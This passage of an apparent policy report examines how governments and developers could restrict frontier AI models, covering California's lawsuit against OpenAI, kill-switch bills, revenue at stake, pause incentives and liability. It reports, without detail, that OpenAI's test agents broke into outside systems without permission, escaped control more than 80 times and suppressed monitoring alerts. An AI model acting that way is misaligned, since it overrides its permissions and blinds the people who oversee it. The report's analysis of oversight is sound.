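His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The complaint mentions, for example, non-public data from Australian government websites in June. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, which is close to the test of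 whether p × L exceeds B.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) traces Bonta's figure of 80 incidents to OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta wants an injunction (a court order to change how OpenAI works), the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would come to $400,000. If the court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The injunction matters most for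 the safety of future models, since a judge could use it to set conditions on testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one from October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, so a developer that published less would have given him less evidence.

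No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations, which he filed almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. By then OpenAI had already paused and resumed training twice.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is at an earlier stage. On 30 September, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes both companies. The FTC can act against deceptive claims and against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh. It used these powers in a 2023 settlement to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using AI-based facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The current investigation doesn't itself restrict anything, and it may end without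 a case.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Evidence required | Speed | Right to be heard | Scope | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control, as used on Fable 5 | No published test | Hours | Informal talks only | Foreign nationals everywhere; in practice, all users | Negotiation; the department can reimpose the control |
| EU, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate"; for risk reduction, a substantiated concern after an evaluation | Probably weeks or months | Optional dialogue; a hearing before any fine; court review | One provider's model in the EU | Fix the problem or make binding commitments |
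| California lawsuit | Proof of the claims in court | Months to file, perhaps years to finish | Full trial and appeal | The defendants' practices | Comply with the order or persuade a court to change it |
| FTC | Proof of deception, or of injury that outweighs the benefits | Months or years | Before the agency's judge or a court | The company's practices | A settlement, or the end of the order |

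Only the export control was fast enough to stop an attack in progress, but it gave the developer the least protection against a mistake. The European procedure is much fairer, but a model could do its worst damage, or its developer could replace it with a newer one, before the Commission finished an evaluation. A lawsuit also comes too late to prevent the damage or to restrict the model before it is replaced, and is better suited to changing how a company behaves in general.

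A power to act within hours would be easier to accept if each order expired after a few days unless the government showed its evidence to the developer and a judge. Officials could then respond to a report like Amazon's on the day it arrived, but would have to drop the restriction soon after if it turned out that Haiku could do the same thing. If the evidence is secret, a judge can still read it in private.

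### Bills in Congress

Anthropic wants the US government to be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in an essay published on 10 June, two days before the order. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he would require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its own lead. The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic kept to its position on the day it lost its two newest models, even though it had strong reason to drop it.

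The most direct proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

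TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers that include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Such harm is strong evidence, and requiring it would protect developers from an order like the one against Fable 5, which was based on what somebody might do with a jailbreak. But for some failures, the government could then act only after people had died. The loss-of-control trigger could apply earlier. It might have covered the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, although those agents were in an internal test and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying to deployed models.

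A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The $1 billion model produces about $33 million of benefit a day, so the maximum penalty would exceed the gain from disobeying unless the developer kept more than 60 percent of that benefit.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would keep any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations off the market until its developer had met the requirements of an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Lieu and Moran's bill would instead let a model run until something went wrong.

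The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Jay Obernolte, comes closest to writing this report's calculation into law. It defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Federally licensed independent organisations would assess the largest developers against that standard. These assessors would have a strong reason to report problems, because an assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had reported the problem, proposed an adequate remedy and been ignored.

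In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on a federal framework. Lieu said in August that he wanted his bill to pass before the end of the year.

A government would need enough staff to use any of these powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI must test every frontier model before release but can't block one, and in which the developer may launch anyway if CAISI misses its deadline. Under that rule, a shortage of testers would let models launch before testing was finished. If developers had to wait for the result instead, the same shortage would keep sound models off the market.

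## What does restricting a profitable system cost, and who pays?

Congress hasn't passed any of these bills, so in the United States developers still make most decisions about whether to restrict their models, and they have a great deal of money at stake.

### A day of sales

Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, so one strong month inflates the result. No outsider has verified the figure, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

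OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from unnamed people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at US$10 billion. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors it was making roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September, but Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put the annual figure near $70 billion.

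| Company | Measure | Amount | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of October | $81 billion | $222 million |
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September | $17 billion | $184 million |
| OpenAI | Run rate, lower report | $50 billion | $137 million |
| OpenAI | Run rate, higher report | $70 billion | $192 million |
| OpenAI | Revenue, July to September | $10 billion | $109 million |

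These figures are unaudited, and the two companies count revenue differently, so the table is a poor guide to which one has more revenue. It does show that each company sells between about $100 million and $220 million a day.

Withdrawing one model costs less than that if customers can switch to an older one. Suppose a model brings in 40 percent of Anthropic's sales, or $89 million a day, and customers move three quarters of that spending to an older Claude model when the new one is withdrawn. Anthropic then loses about $22 million a day, a tenth of its sales.

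Any estimate of how much business a restriction would send to rivals is a guess. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers prefer new models, but that figure doesn't show what they would do without them. Some would accept an older Claude, and others would go to a rival and perhaps stay there.

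The 19 days without Fable 5 fell almost entirely in the June quarter, when Anthropic's revenue still rose by more than 140 percent. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before it was withdrawn, so Anthropic mostly lost potential sales rather than existing revenue. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for months would probably cost more.

Restricting a model could now also lower Anthropic's share price. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 1 percent fall would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion, equal to 79 days of the company's sales. But shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to put a model back on the market, because the founders hold a special share with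 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### Monitoring and delay

Milder measures cost less per day, but a developer may pay for them every day. If running OpenAI's models cost half of the lower revenue figure, and monitoring added the 20 percent that OpenAI estimates, monitoring all of that work would cost about $14 million a day. That is about $5 billion a year, or more than a month of sales. The actual cost depends on how much of the work OpenAI monitors.

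Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that tighter security has also delayed OpenAI's frontier research. Delaying training loses no sales at first, because customers keep paying for existing models, but it may cost a lot if a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

### What customers lose

Suppose a customer pays $100 for answers from an AI model that are worth $300 to her. When the model is shut off, she pays the same developer $80 for an older model whose answers are worth $250. Her gain falls from $200 to $170, so she loses $30 and the developer loses $20 in sales. The developer's accounts would show only $20 of the $50 total loss.

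The example also leaves out the work of switching models. A company that has built software on one model has to test the replacement, rewrite its instructions and find the tasks that no longer work. The law firm Steptoe concluded from Fable 5 that nobody should let anything critical depend on a single model. It added that global firms might one day have to set staff access by citizenship, since the order applied to foreign nationals.

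Some losses fall on people who never use the model. Steptoe describes an open letter in which security specialists led by Alex Stamos asked the government to lift the controls because the restrictions had taken the best models away from defenders. If a restriction delays a model's discovery of a flaw in a hospital's software by a month, attackers have another month to exploit it. Restricting a model with hacking skills therefore also harms security, and B has to include that harm.

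### Keeping the revenue, sharing the harm

If a developer keeps the whole benefit of the $1 billion model but bears only a tenth of the harm, it would withdraw the model only once the chance of a defect reached 10 percent, instead of 1 percent. So it would keep selling a model that an audit has flagged and that has a 9.1 percent chance of a defect.

Anthropic no longer fits the usual explanation for such a small share well, which is that the company would go bankrupt before it had paid everyone. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its listing and a private sale of shares have since brought in about $105 billion. It could pay for $100 billion of harm if a court ordered it to, so its share now depends more on whether victims can prove their case. OpenAI is in a weaker position, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

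The old explanation holds for even larger disasters. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

### Pausing while a rival carries on

In a hypothetical example, two competing developers are each deciding whether to pause for six weeks. A pause costs a developer $1 billion in delay but saves it $2 billion in expected harm. If only one pauses, customers worth $4 billion move to the other.

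| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | +$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Developer carries on | +$4 billion | $0 |

Two rival developers would both be better off if they both paused than if they both carried on. But each earns $3 billion more by carrying on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses. Each could refuse to go first even if it sincerely wanted a pause.

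In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for handling its more dangerous models. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Now it doesn't have to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors, though it promises to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it no longer made sense for one company to make such promises alone while rivals raced ahead.

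Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm limits the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition for pausing, which requires a significant lead, may also seldom be met. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a few months isn't a significant lead, the promise to pause has little force.

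In September Amodei tried to change the game instead. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed coordination between companies on the pace of development, international cooperation, and embedded evaluators, which Anthropic pledged to host. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Musk endorsed the essay. Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, and President Trump promised at the end of the month never to "stifle" AI. If the other companies paused without Meta or the government, they would risk the loss in the table's upper right corner.

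On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed on its own anyway, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no incident had prompted the delay. So a company can pause alone when the pause is short, perhaps because it fears a stolen or misaligned model more than losing six weeks.

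### Growing dependence

Stopping a model costs more the longer it has been running. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) adds that two business customers supply about a fifth of its revenue, so a complaint from either could strongly influence the company.

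Developers depend on their models too. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Switching off a suspect model could therefore slow the people trying to find out what is wrong with it.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September. That is $194 million a day, compared with a revenue run rate of $222 million a day. Some of the contracts require payment even for computing that Anthropic doesn't use, so its costs wouldn't fall much if its customers left. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its finances.

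Anthropic could still afford a short shutdown. If it had sold nothing for 19 days at its October run rate, it would have lost $4.2 billion in revenue, less than 2 percent of the money it had at the end of June plus what it has raised since. A short shutdown threatens its growth and its lead much more than its survival.

### Does money decide?

Developers have accepted losses and financial risk. OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and warns that the government's response may cost it material revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Amodei has written that Anthropic probably lost much of its lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, whatever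 the business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The post accepts that the schedule probably did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) confirms that the prospectus gave the delay as more than a month.

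Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's listing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. But a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

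Nearly all of developers' voluntary restrictions in 2026 applied to training runs, internal use and models not yet on sale. The only well-documented recall of a frontier model already on general sale was that of Fable 5, which followed a government order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model mainly responsible but kept GPT-5.6 Sol in use.

Either money or good judgment could explain this pattern. An unreleased model has no customers to let down, so the case for holding it back doesn't need to be as strong. Sol had also done less, and OpenAI found that the usual ChatGPT setting could make such attacks far rarer. The question would be settled by seeing what a developer does when it has strong evidence against its best-selling model and no good replacement, but none has publicly faced that choice yet.

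For now, money seems to affect which restrictions developers choose more than whether they accept any. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't. The February policy change is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety rule, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

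Aviation, unlike AI, has had a best-selling product with strong evidence that it was unsafe. In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

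China's regulator grounded the plane the next day, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA declared it airworthy that day. European regulators grounded it on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

The American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, including compensation to airlines, which had to cancel flights or use other planes. The fault lay in software that relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the plane's nose down. Before the MAX could carry passengers again, the FAA required Boeing to make the software compare two sensors and act only once. Airlines also had to change some wiring, retrain pilots in simulators and test-fly each stored plane.

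Regulators with less at stake in Boeing's success acted first, and they were right not to wait for an explanation. That is a good argument for letting more than one authority order a restriction. But with Fable 5, the developer's own government ordered the restriction on much weaker evidence.

The comparison fails in a more important way on the return to service. Investigators could trace the crashes to a sensor and a piece of code, and engineers could test the repair against that explanation. With an opaque model, a developer may only be able to show that the bad behaviour has stopped in tests. A 20-month grounding would also outlast most frontier models, and an AI developer, unlike a plane's, may need the grounded system to help design the repair.

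### Changing the incentive

Liability works on the first mechanism directly, by making the developer pay for more of the harm. But to prove negligence, a victim must usually show what the developer should have done differently, which is hard when nobody can explain the model's behaviour. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show this, because the developer pays for harm its model causes even if it took care. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and could not collect more from the developer than it has.

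Compulsory insurance would make companies pay now for part of a future loss, and insurers could charge less for a model with a tested fallback or a good monitor. Governments would probably have to cover losses too large for insurers, and should then have a say in which models run.

The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of sales. That wouldn't deter a company from defying an order that stopped all its sales for a month. If customers can switch to an older model and the company loses only a tenth of its sales, the same fine equals about 110 days of lost sales. If the penalty grows each day, a company can't pay once and carry on. The $20 million a day in the AI Kill Switch Act is close to the $22 million that Anthropic would lose each day by withdrawing the model in the earlier example.

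An agreed pause also needs a penalty for breaking it. In the example with two developers, each gains $3 billion by breaking the agreement, so it won't hold unless a developer that breaks it would lose more than that through the penalty or damage to its reputation. Evaluators would also have to check that both had stopped. Competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

A law that applies to every developer avoids much of this. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, but it exempts safety work and decides what counts as safety work. American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American companies lead them by at most 6 to 12 months, which is longer than one 60-to-90-day wait, but repeated waits could use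 up that lead.

Fallback models are the cheapest remedy and need no new law. A developer could keep its previous model running at low volume, let customers test their products on it, and switch some traffic to it every month to check that the change works. A restriction would then cost everyone less, including customers, so weaker evidence would be enough to justify one. The developer would have to reserve some computing power for the older model, which it might rather use for the new one. The fallback also has to be free of the fault, and a flaw that came from shared training data, as the goblins did, could be present in both models.
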